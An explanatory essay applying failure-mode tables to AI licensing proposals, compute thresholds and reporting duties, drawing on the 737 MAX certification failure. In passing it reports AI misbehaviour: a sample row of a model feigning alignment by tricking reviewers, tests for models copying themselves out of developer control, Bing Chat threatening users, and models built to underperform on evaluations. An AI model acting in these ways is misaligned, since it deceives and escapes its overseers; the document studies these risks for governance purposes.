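# Failure tables for AI licensing, compute thresholds and reporting duties: what they catch and what they miss

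## What a failure table is, and the three kinds of AI rule it is applied to

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how something could go wrong. An analyst divides a product or process into parts and records the ways each part can fail in a table, with one row for each failure. The guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* can be summarised as six questions: how each component can fail, what might cause the failure, what its effects could be, how serious they are, how anyone would detect the failure, and what safeguards could keep it from causing an accident.

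Engineers devised the method for hardware, but those questions can also be asked of a clause in a statute, which has a job it may fail to do. Three kinds of rule recur in laws and proposals on the most capable AI models. A compute threshold applies legal duties to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. A licence is permission that a developer must get from an agency before training or releasing a model. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about a training run, a risk assessment or an incident. Governments adopted some of these rules in 2023 and 2024 and have since revoked at least one, so it is possible to compare the failures an analyst could have listed at the end of 2024 with those that then occurred.

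### From a military procedure to hospital wards

The US military published the first description of the method in 1949, under the number MIL-P-1629. Until then, engineers usually finished a design and tested it afterwards. The new procedure required them to predict failures, rate them, and deal with the worst before releasing the design (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model*, 2026). Aviation took it up in the 1960s. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) recommended that aerospace engineers use it early in design work. The extra C stands for criticality, a ranking of the failures by importance.

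According to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019), a short account from a patient-safety organisation, NASA used the method as early as the Apollo missions, and Ford brought it to the car industry while under attack over the safety of its Pinto. But Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) found that writers disagree about who originated the method and when, and that Ford and Toyota were both using it before 1977, the year some accounts say Ford invented it.

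In 2001 the US Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, designed a version of the failure table for health care. *Using health care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and Bagian, 2002) describes it and gives a complete worked example. Hospital staff score failures on four-point scales instead of the ten-point scales engineers use. They score how hard a failure is to detect only after a decision tree has shown that the failure warrants action, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains. By 2018, when the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, issued the third edition of its *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, the method covered hardware, software and human action in any combination. The examples in its annexes include a coffee-maker, a paint-spraying line and the ordering of a drug from a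 pharmacy.

Failure tables have been widely used but often done poorly. The US military conceded in the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) that engineers had made little use of the analysis to improve designs, mainly because it came too late or was done separately from the design work. In 1991 the engineer McKinney checked the tables of nine suppliers whose contracts required them to follow that standard. Every supplier's tables had at least some of the seven faults he was looking for, including missing causes and too narrow a scope. Perreault and colleagues, who retell the case, attribute many such complaints to timing, because the standards call for an early start but some of the information a full table needs, such as the physical cause of each failure, is available only once detailed design is under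 way.

### One row, filled in

The table's layout varies between industries. The columns below follow the sample from Perreault and colleagues, with a household smoke alarm as the product. The ratings are illustrative.

| Column | What goes in it | Smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The part under study | Battery |
| Function | What the part is there to do | Powers the sensor and the horn at all times |
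| Failure mode | How the part fails to do it | Delivers too little current |
| Local effect | What happens at the part | Sensor and horn stop working |
| Final effect | What happens to the user | Residents sleep through a fire |
| Cause | What produces the failure mode | The battery ran down and nobody replaced it |
| Existing control | What already prevents or reveals it | The alarm chirps for weeks as the charge drops |
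| Severity | 1 to 10, with 10 the worst | 10 |
| Occurrence | 1 to 10, with 10 the most likely | 6 |
| Detection | 1 to 10, with 10 the hardest to notice in time | 2 |
| Action | What to change | Wire the alarm to the mains and keep the battery as a reserve |

The failure mode is the unacceptable behaviour (too little current), not its cause. Whether something counts as a cause, mode or effect depends on the part under study. "No power", for example, is an effect in the battery's row and a cause in the horn's.

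Analysts have traditionally ranked the rows by the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three ratings:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. For the battery it is 10 × 6 × 2 = 120. If mains wiring lowers occurrence from 6 to 2, the RPN falls to 40. Severity stays at 10, because analysts score it assuming the failure has happened.

Another row might cover the alarm's plastic casing, which yellows with age. Hardly anyone minds (severity 2), it is fairly common (occurrence 6), and no factory inspection would reveal it (detection 10). The RPN is again 120, so a discoloured casing ties with a silent alarm. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) uses the same pair of ratings to show why the car industry gave up the RPN, which also has other flaws. In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations,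 AIAG and VDA, merged their manuals into one handbook, and AIAG (2019) announced that lookup tables of "action priority" would replace the multiplication. The user looks up the combination of ratings and gets a priority of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection, so the battery comes out high and the casing low. If the priority is high, the team must either act or write down why the present safeguards suffice. The priority ranks what to do first and does not measure how large the risk is.

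Analysts use prompts to find failure modes. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard requires them to test every function against a list of typical conditions: it operates too early, fails to operate on time, operates intermittently, fails to stop, stops partway, or operates weakly. In the case of the smoke alarm, the horn might go off over burnt toast, stay silent in smoke, cut in and out, keep sounding after the smoke has cleared, stop mid-alarm, or be too faint to wake anybody. The prompts are crude, but they turn up failures that an analyst thinking only of flat batteries would miss.

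### One failure at a time

When filling in the battery's row, the analyst assumed that the sensor and horn worked and that the residents could hear. The 1980 standard requires the analyst to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system" while tracing its effects. This rule keeps the work manageable, because a device with 100 possible failures needs only 100 rows, while covering every pair of failures would add 4,950 more.

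The military recognized the limits of analyzing failures one at a time and wrote exceptions into its standard. If a failure would go undetected, the analyst must also consider the effects of a second failure. If there is a backup, the analyst must include the conditions that trigger it. The standard also requires analysis of multiple failures that could end in catastrophe. However, the usual table has no separate columns for these, and one weakness Barsalou lists is that FMEA leaves out failures caused by several events together.

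Suppose a family has two smoke alarms, one on each floor. The table lists the upstairs alarm as an existing control for the downstairs one, which lowers the ratings. But if the family bought both batteries on the same day, both will run down in the same month, leaving the family unprotected even though each row in the table is correct. The IEC calls this common-cause failure, in which several items that would otherwise be considered independent fail because of a single cause. Partly for this reason, other techniques, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), begin with who controls what instead of with a list of parts.

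### From machine parts to clauses

A statute has no components in the engineer's sense, but the 1980 standard covers systems whose hardware an analyst cannot itemise. The analyst lists the outputs the system should produce and asks how each could fail. The car industry's handbook likewise puts function analysis before failure analysis in its seven steps (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The IEC definition of an "item" includes people, and a human failure mode can be an omission as well as an act, so a failure table can have a row for an agency that never opens a file.

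To apply the method to law, an analyst writes down the purpose of each clause as a sentence that events could prove false. "Promotes trustworthy AI" is not such a sentence, because no event would contradict it. The wording also determines which failures the table can include. If the analyst writes that a compute threshold "brings every model above the limit into scope", the sentence is false only if a developer miscounts or conceals a training run. If the analyst writes that it "brings every model able to cause a catastrophe into scope", the threshold can fail even if every developer obeys it, since a dangerous model may have been trained with less computation than the limit. The second wording is better because legislators care about danger, and the amount of computation is only a measurable proxy for it.

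The military's prompts also apply to these rules. A threshold operates too early when it catches a harmless model. A report fails to operate on time when it arrives after the developer has released the model. A duty fails to stop when it still binds developers whose models have turned out to pose little risk. An incident report operates weakly when it contains too little information for the authority to act on.

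Andrews (1984), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, recommended a variant of the method for evaluating policy proposals. The fullest description of this use is Boston University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Legislative Process* (2018), a post in which Andrew McDonough, a recent law graduate, treats a bill as the new product. He would have a team of four to six people run the analysis between a committee's hearings and its vote, when members know a good deal and can still change the text. The team would bring the bill's drafters together with people who must obey or administer the law. For a criminal-justice bill, it might include a police officer, a prosecutor, a public defender and a legislative attorney.

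McDonough also suggests that the team could review only the bill's language, not the underlying plan. For AI rules this would be a serious restriction. The team would find an ambiguous definition of training, but questioning whether computation is a good proxy for danger would be outside its scope.

### Thresholds, licences and reporting duties

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, a single processor would take about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands at once. A compute threshold is an amount of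 training compute written into law. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a large scale. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the most concrete threshold regime at present. The United States had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

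Counting operations is practical because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. A model's abilities indicate danger more reliably, but nobody can test them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and think it should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. An analyst who accepts that limited role will write a more modest function sentence than one who expects the threshold to determine the safety measures too.

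Most rules let a developer act and answer for breaches later, but a licensing regime makes the activity unlawful until an agency approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a regime (the initials refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). Under it, a government would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, meaning those at the leading edge of capability. It could also make access to the newest AI chips, which are in short supply, conditional on joining the scheme. A licence needs at least two function sentences: "nobody trains a covered model without permission" and "the agency refuses permission when a model is unsafe". The first can fail if developers evade it. The second depends on the agency's staff, knowledge and independence, which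 a statute can only partly secure.

Some reporting duties give authorities advance notice of plans and training runs. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a provider to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of a model above the threshold. Other duties cover events, and the same Act requires the provider of such a model to report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, explains that authorities need a way to learn what happens after release because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious harm. Bodies that already regulate a field may be able to act on what they learn. A fair function sentence for incident reporting would be "the authority learns of every serious incident in time to act".

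Much then depends on the existing-control column. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The main safeguard against a false report is therefore the developer's honesty, so the table's detection rating should be high.

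The one-failure rule causes problems when a single statute combines these instruments. In the EU AI Act, crossing the 10^25 threshold triggers duties to notify, to evaluate the model and to report serious incidents. An analyst who writes the row "provider reports an incident late" must assume that the threshold has already put the provider in scope. If it has not, no report was due and there is no late report to detect.

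### Lists without tables

Few published FMEA tables cover AI statutes, and most concern AI systems themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes a table of failure modes, from mislabelled training data to software tools that time out, with their causes, warning signs and controls. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample row for the training meant to make a model follow human intentions. The failure mode is that the model only pretends to follow them, the cause is that training rewarded outputs that trick human reviewers, and the chance of detection is extremely low. Rows like these describe what a regulator is worried about, but not how the regulator's own rules might fail.

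The closest thing to a catalogue of that second kind is *GPS-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases that sorts governance failures into recurring pathways. It draws on cyber security, public health, export controls and finance as well as AI. Its method assigned unseen cases to pathways with an accuracy of 0.75, which rose to 0.83 when it was given examples from outside AI. This is modest support for engineers' existing practice of starting a new table from the failures of older, similar products.

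Otherwise, policy papers list the failures in prose. Heim and Koessler warn that some models with little training compute may be dangerous and that a threshold may catch too many models or too few. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the cutoff value. *Beyond Training* adds that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model uses when it runs after training. Papers like these describe failure modes, causes and often a remedy, but they seldom give a number for how likely each failure is or how hard it would be to notice, so whoever turns the prose into a table has to provide those ratings.

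## 2023: proposals to license frontier AI, and the agency that would have to run them

In 2023 senators, company heads and researchers in the United States proposed several kinds of licence for frontier AI. Many objections concerned the agency that would run the licensing, because it would have to recognise an unsafe model when the developer presented it as safe.

### What the proposals would have licensed

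On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to *Senate Hearing 118-037* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would introduce. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences when necessary. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as whether they can copy themselves out of their developer's control, and outside experts would audit the results. When another senator asked where to set the licensing threshold, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to change over time. He preferred to base it on a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

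In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 co-authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They described a licence to release a frontier model widely, which a developer would keep only while it met safety standards, and possibly a second licence to develop one. They suggested the second because a model can be stolen before release, and a developer may use a model internally without ever releasing it. To get this second licence, a developer might have to protect the model against theft and assess the risks before each training run.

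In September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a one-page framework for legislation (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023). A company would qualify for a licence by maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework sets no minimum test result, so a developer with an excellent testing programme could meet the stated conditions even if its model did badly in the tests.

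| | What needs a licence | At what stage | Who grants it | Can the agency revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI efforts above a set scale of capabilities | Tests before release | A new agency, with outside auditors | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models that could severely endanger the public | Wide release, perhaps also development | A government regulator, new or existing | Yes |
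| Blumenthal and Hawley | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Not fixed, though testing must come before release | An independent oversight body | Not mentioned |

The proposals also differed on whether to license existing models. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, already on the market, as an example of what their licence would cover. Altman told the senators that he had future, more powerful systems in mind, and Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing existing models might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

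Other supporters included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Matheny's Senate testimony. But IBM's witness at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, doubted that the country needed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that a licence is not enough by itself, especially if it covers only the most capable systems.

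### An agency that cannot judge the evidence

After Altman described the agency he proposed, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anybody else was qualified, and Altman, whose company would need a licence from the agency, offered to send him recommendations.

If nobody on the agency's staff can tell a sound safety case from a weak one, it may license a dangerous model without breaking any of its own rules. One cause of this problem is a shortage of experts, since AI companies can pay far more than a government. Another is that the tests are immature. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no robust, comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities existed yet. Hiring would help with the first cause but only slowly with the second, because even a well-staffed agency would need reliable tests.

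Many advocates of licensing had drug approval in mind as a model, and drug approval depends heavily on good tests. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. They call this approach approval regulation, in which a company must run experiments to a minimum standard and the government bases its permission on them at least in part. A drug company submits a fixed substance for a named disease, and the FDA can compare patients who took it with patients who did not, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA would work, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms.

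The proponents' answer was to build up expertise first. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in attracting specialists, and wanted outside experts to examine models before release. These experts would need experience with the latest models, enough access to test them realistically, and enough time and money, because they warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard, in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, went further, arguing that policymakers should first improve the government's understanding of AI's risks rather than rush into regulation, because only a few self-interested companies knew much about those risks.

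Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because the companies control much of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained its cause. A regulator that waited to understand such behaviour before acting could wait indefinitely, so the paper recommends that the first rules make companies produce and share information.

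### Leaning on the applicant

An agency that lacks expertise cannot evaluate an application itself, so its staff will be tempted to accept the applicant's evaluation. In a failure table, the inability to evaluate is the effect in one row and the cause in the next. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, told the witnesses at the U.S. Senate hearing that Congress could create ten agencies, but that without scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them".

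Over time the dependence can turn into regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Hawley said at the hearing that this usually happened, and suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying at the hearing, objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more. By September Hawley had backed a framework that included both a licence and a right to sue.

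That framework also calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can join companies they regulated, regular rotation of posts, and independent experts. Most of these controls address officials' motives and would do little to help an honest official who cannot follow the technical argument and has only the applicant to ask.

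Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered a way round the hiring problem. Under their proposal for "regulatory markets", the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, which could pay market salaries and compete to find better methods. The firms might also compete for developers' business by being lenient, so Hadfield and Clark would have the state audit them and withdraw the licences of lax ones. Judging a handful of regulators would be easier for officials than judging every model, but they would still need to be able to recognise bad oversight.

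### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States had long let applicants' own staff do part of a regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, and the law allows it to delegate some of the checking to manufacturers' employees. From 2009 Boeing had a standing unit to do this, which grew to about 1,500 people. Boeing paid them, but those authorised to act for the FAA were legally obliged to put the agency's requirements first. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the unit.

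The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading made it push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading set off the same software. The two crashes killed 346 people.

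The Transportation Department's inspector general traced how the FAA lost track of the software. At first the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During flight testing that year, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail but did not send certification documents describing the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

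In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that people in Boeing's unit had some of the missing knowledge. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

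Boeing's engineers had also analysed how MCAS itself could fail, but they made a mistake that the one-failure rule makes more likely. The National Transportation Safety Board found that they had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS movement without the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. In the real flights, the pilots faced several warnings at once, which made it harder for them to respond as quickly as Boeing had relied on them to do.

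For the regulator, the case would fill the following row.

| Column | Delegated certification |
|---|---|
| Item | Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA |
| Function | Tell the FAA about every hazard they learn of |
| Failure mode | They know of a hazard and do not report it |
| Local effect | FAA engineers assess an outdated description of the software |
| Final effect | The FAA certifies an aircraft that one faulty sensor can bring down |
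| Cause | The company that wants approval pays the people checking it, and the FAA has too few engineers to check their work |
| Existing control | The employees' legal duty to the FAA, and its oversight office |

Suppose an analyst had scored this row in 2016, with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3. With a legal duty and an oversight office in the control column, a detection rating of 2 would have looked reasonable, for an RPN of 60. After the official findings, a detection rating of 9 would be fairer, for an RPN of 270. The numbers are illustrative, but analysts often make the error of giving credit for a safeguard because it exists in the rules, without checking whether it works. This was also a common-cause failure, because the safeguard depended on the company it was supposed to check, so commercial pressure could weaken both the design and the review of the design.

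Some investigators blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and advised keeping it. A lack of experts doesn't fully explain the failure either, since an FAA with twice as many engineers could still have missed a change that Boeing did not document. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve a company's representatives itself, and it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

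An AI agency would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of accident data and detailed technical standards, and to which Boeing's representatives at least had a formal duty. If the agency's officials informally asked a developer's researchers what a test result meant, the researchers would have no such duty unless the statute created one.

### Reviews slower than releases

Even if the agency acquires the expertise, it may take longer to review a model than developers take to replace it. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, whereas Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent well over six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge applicants fees and hire reviewers with the money, and by 2017 reviews took less than a year. But Jonathan Darrow and colleagues,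 who studied drug approvals from 1983 to 2018, found that the FDA had also come to accept weaker evidence. A control that reduces the risk of slow reviews can therefore increase the risk of poor judgement, and an analyst who scores each row of the failure table separately will miss this.

Updates make the problem worse, because developers keep changing models after release and the agency must decide which changes require a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe expected changes in advance, so that one approval covers them all. This suits a device that does one thing, but a general-purpose model can gain abilities from new software tools or better instructions that no one anticipated in the application.

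Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. That is fast enough, but it puts the developer back in charge of the check. Altman made a more general argument for licensing. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a regulator would have only a few to watch.

### Developers outside the licence, and those it protects

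In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a licence does nothing about developers who ignore it. They made the argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The usual control is to require data centres to report customers who use very large amounts of computation, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to become less effective as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, took 384 Nvidia A100 processors 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest Amazon cloud rate they quote. They concluded that licensing would help for a few years at most before a given capability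 became affordable to too many people to police.

How much this weakens the case for licensing depends on which models are dangerous. If the danger lies mainly in the newest and most capable models, licensing can continue to cover them, because they stay expensive. If it lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, the cost of that ability will keep falling and licensing will eventually miss developers who have it. Altman proposed lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, but a lower threshold catches more developers, including the start-ups he wanted to leave alone.

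The other objection is that a licence protects the companies that already have one from competition by those start-ups. Applying costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so the burden is heaviest for newcomers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that concentration creates safety problems, because a flaw in one model affects every application built on it. They regard the lobbying for a licence as a form of regulatory capture.

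Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies to reduce small developers' compliance costs, and Altman said that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Exempting smaller developers helps newcomers only until they become serious competitors, which is when the cost of a licence starts to matter to the incumbents. Altman's stake in the outcome is a good reason to scrutinise his proposal but does not show that it is wrong. IBM was also an incumbent, and its witness spoke against a new agency.

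### A licence too costly to revoke

Senator Lindsey Graham liked licences because an agency can take them away, and a company that could lose its business has a strong reason to behave. The threat works only if the company believes the agency would carry it out. Revoking a licence becomes harder for officials as a model becomes more widely used, because hospitals, banks and software firms may depend on it and would be harmed along with the developer.

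The FAA faced this choice after the first 737 MAX crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, after many other countries had done so. Regulators also hesitate over much smaller sanctions. Almost 55 per cent of the clinical trials in one sample broke the federal rules on reporting results. The rules carry penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but as of 2020 officials had avoided imposing them.

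According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A developer with such an interest can demand a fair procedure before the agency takes it away, and the model may stay in use during that procedure. Revocation also comes too late if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, because the copies remain.

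Anderljung and colleagues propose that a regulator first publish the names of developers who break the rules, then fine them, and revoke a licence only in serious cases, as financial regulators do. Their paper also advises developers to keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, and not to release one for download until it appears safe enough. These steps would make it easier for an agency to act early, but someone would still have to decide which breaches were serious. That decision would again depend on the agency's ability to judge evidence, the first row of the table.

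Congress never passed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing before release and penalise those who refuse, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The United States has not enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models, so no American agency has yet had to grant, refuse or revoke a licence for one. The evidence on how a licensing agency would fail comes mainly from regulators of other industries, such as aircraft and drugs, and from AI regulators with weaker powers.

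## 2023 to 2024: compute thresholds enter the law, and their obsolescence is forecast

While the licensing proposals stalled in Congress, the White House and the European Union adopted compute thresholds within six weeks of each other. Both used the kind of threshold that Altman had called easiest, but developers that crossed it had to provide the authorities with reports and tests, not get their permission.

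### How lawmakers chose the numbers

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of its red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do harm). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

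The general threshold was set just above the compute used for the best models of the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts it at roughly five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model above it. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that the people who wrote such rules wanted to separate the leading systems of the day from a more powerful next generation, and acknowledged that the number was an imperfect place to start.

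The European figure came out of negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no such category, as the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*, their survey of the thresholds in force in 2026. By December 2023 the member states disagreed about whether to regulate the most capable models at all. Spain, which was chairing the Council of member-state governments, wanted stricter rules for them, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, negotiators met for 22 hours on 6 and 7 December and provisionally agreed on terms close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. Any model above 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as "systemic", and an annex would list other criteria, such as the number of business users, for designating more models (summarised in Open Future's *Final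 compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges*, 2023). The day after the final deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) complained that even models at 10^24 carried safety and cybersecurity risks that governments could not leave to self-regulation.

The Commission explained its threshold by saying that the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a Canadian AI developer, adds that the figure approximated the compute used to train the most advanced models so far. Europe therefore set its threshold at about the level of the leading models, while the United States set its own just above them. Neither threshold marked a point where experiments had found that danger begins.

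California nearly adopted a third version. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

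Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming optimistic chip rental prices and counting only the final training run. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's cost condition, rather than its operation count, would have decided which models it covered. They also cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. After one doubling, a developer could have used nearly 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The effective threshold would have risen every year without anyone deciding to raise it, which would have helped small developers but let more capable models fall outside the bill.

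### Why count operations at all

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More training compute predictably lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and because more people rely on them. These correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, so they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter.

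The measure also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, more than most universities and start-ups could afford. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, imposing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although some smaller platforms may do more harm than some larger ones.

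Counting a model's users or testing its abilities is closer to what legislators care about than measuring compute, but the results arrive too late. It is also hard to prove with a test that a model lacks an ability, and a developer that knew about a test could design a model to do badly on it. After the California veto, the newsletter Transformer argued in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that without some first filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, and only the largest companies could afford them.

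Casper and colleagues make a narrower argument that is harder to dispute. If the only duty is to register a model with the government, a badly placed threshold does little harm, and the government learns much more about who is building what. They think compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate models well. An agency with too few experts to judge a safety case could still check how many operations were used to train a model.

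That defence weakens as the duties grow. The US order mostly required developers to share information, but the EU AI Act also makes developers above the threshold assess and reduce risks and secure their models against theft. Heim and Koessler reply that the Act lets providers show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and that the codes of practice can match safeguards to test results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both corrections require someone to evaluate the individual model, which is the work the threshold was meant to save.

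### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways of choosing data. Suppose a capability takes C operations to reach today, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years the same capability takes

C / g^t

operations. The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which gives

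t = log 10 / log g

If g is 3, t is about 2.1 years. So if a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations now, a developer could reach it with 10^25 in a little over two years and with 10^24 in a little over four.

Policy writers were using somewhat lower estimates around 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, both for image classifiers and for language models. That makes g about 2.5, so a tenfold fall takes two and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against licensing with a 44-fold fall for an image classifier between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7 a year if all of it came from efficiency. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take more than four years. Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold would be badly out of date within a few years, and legislators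 usually expect a statute to last longer.

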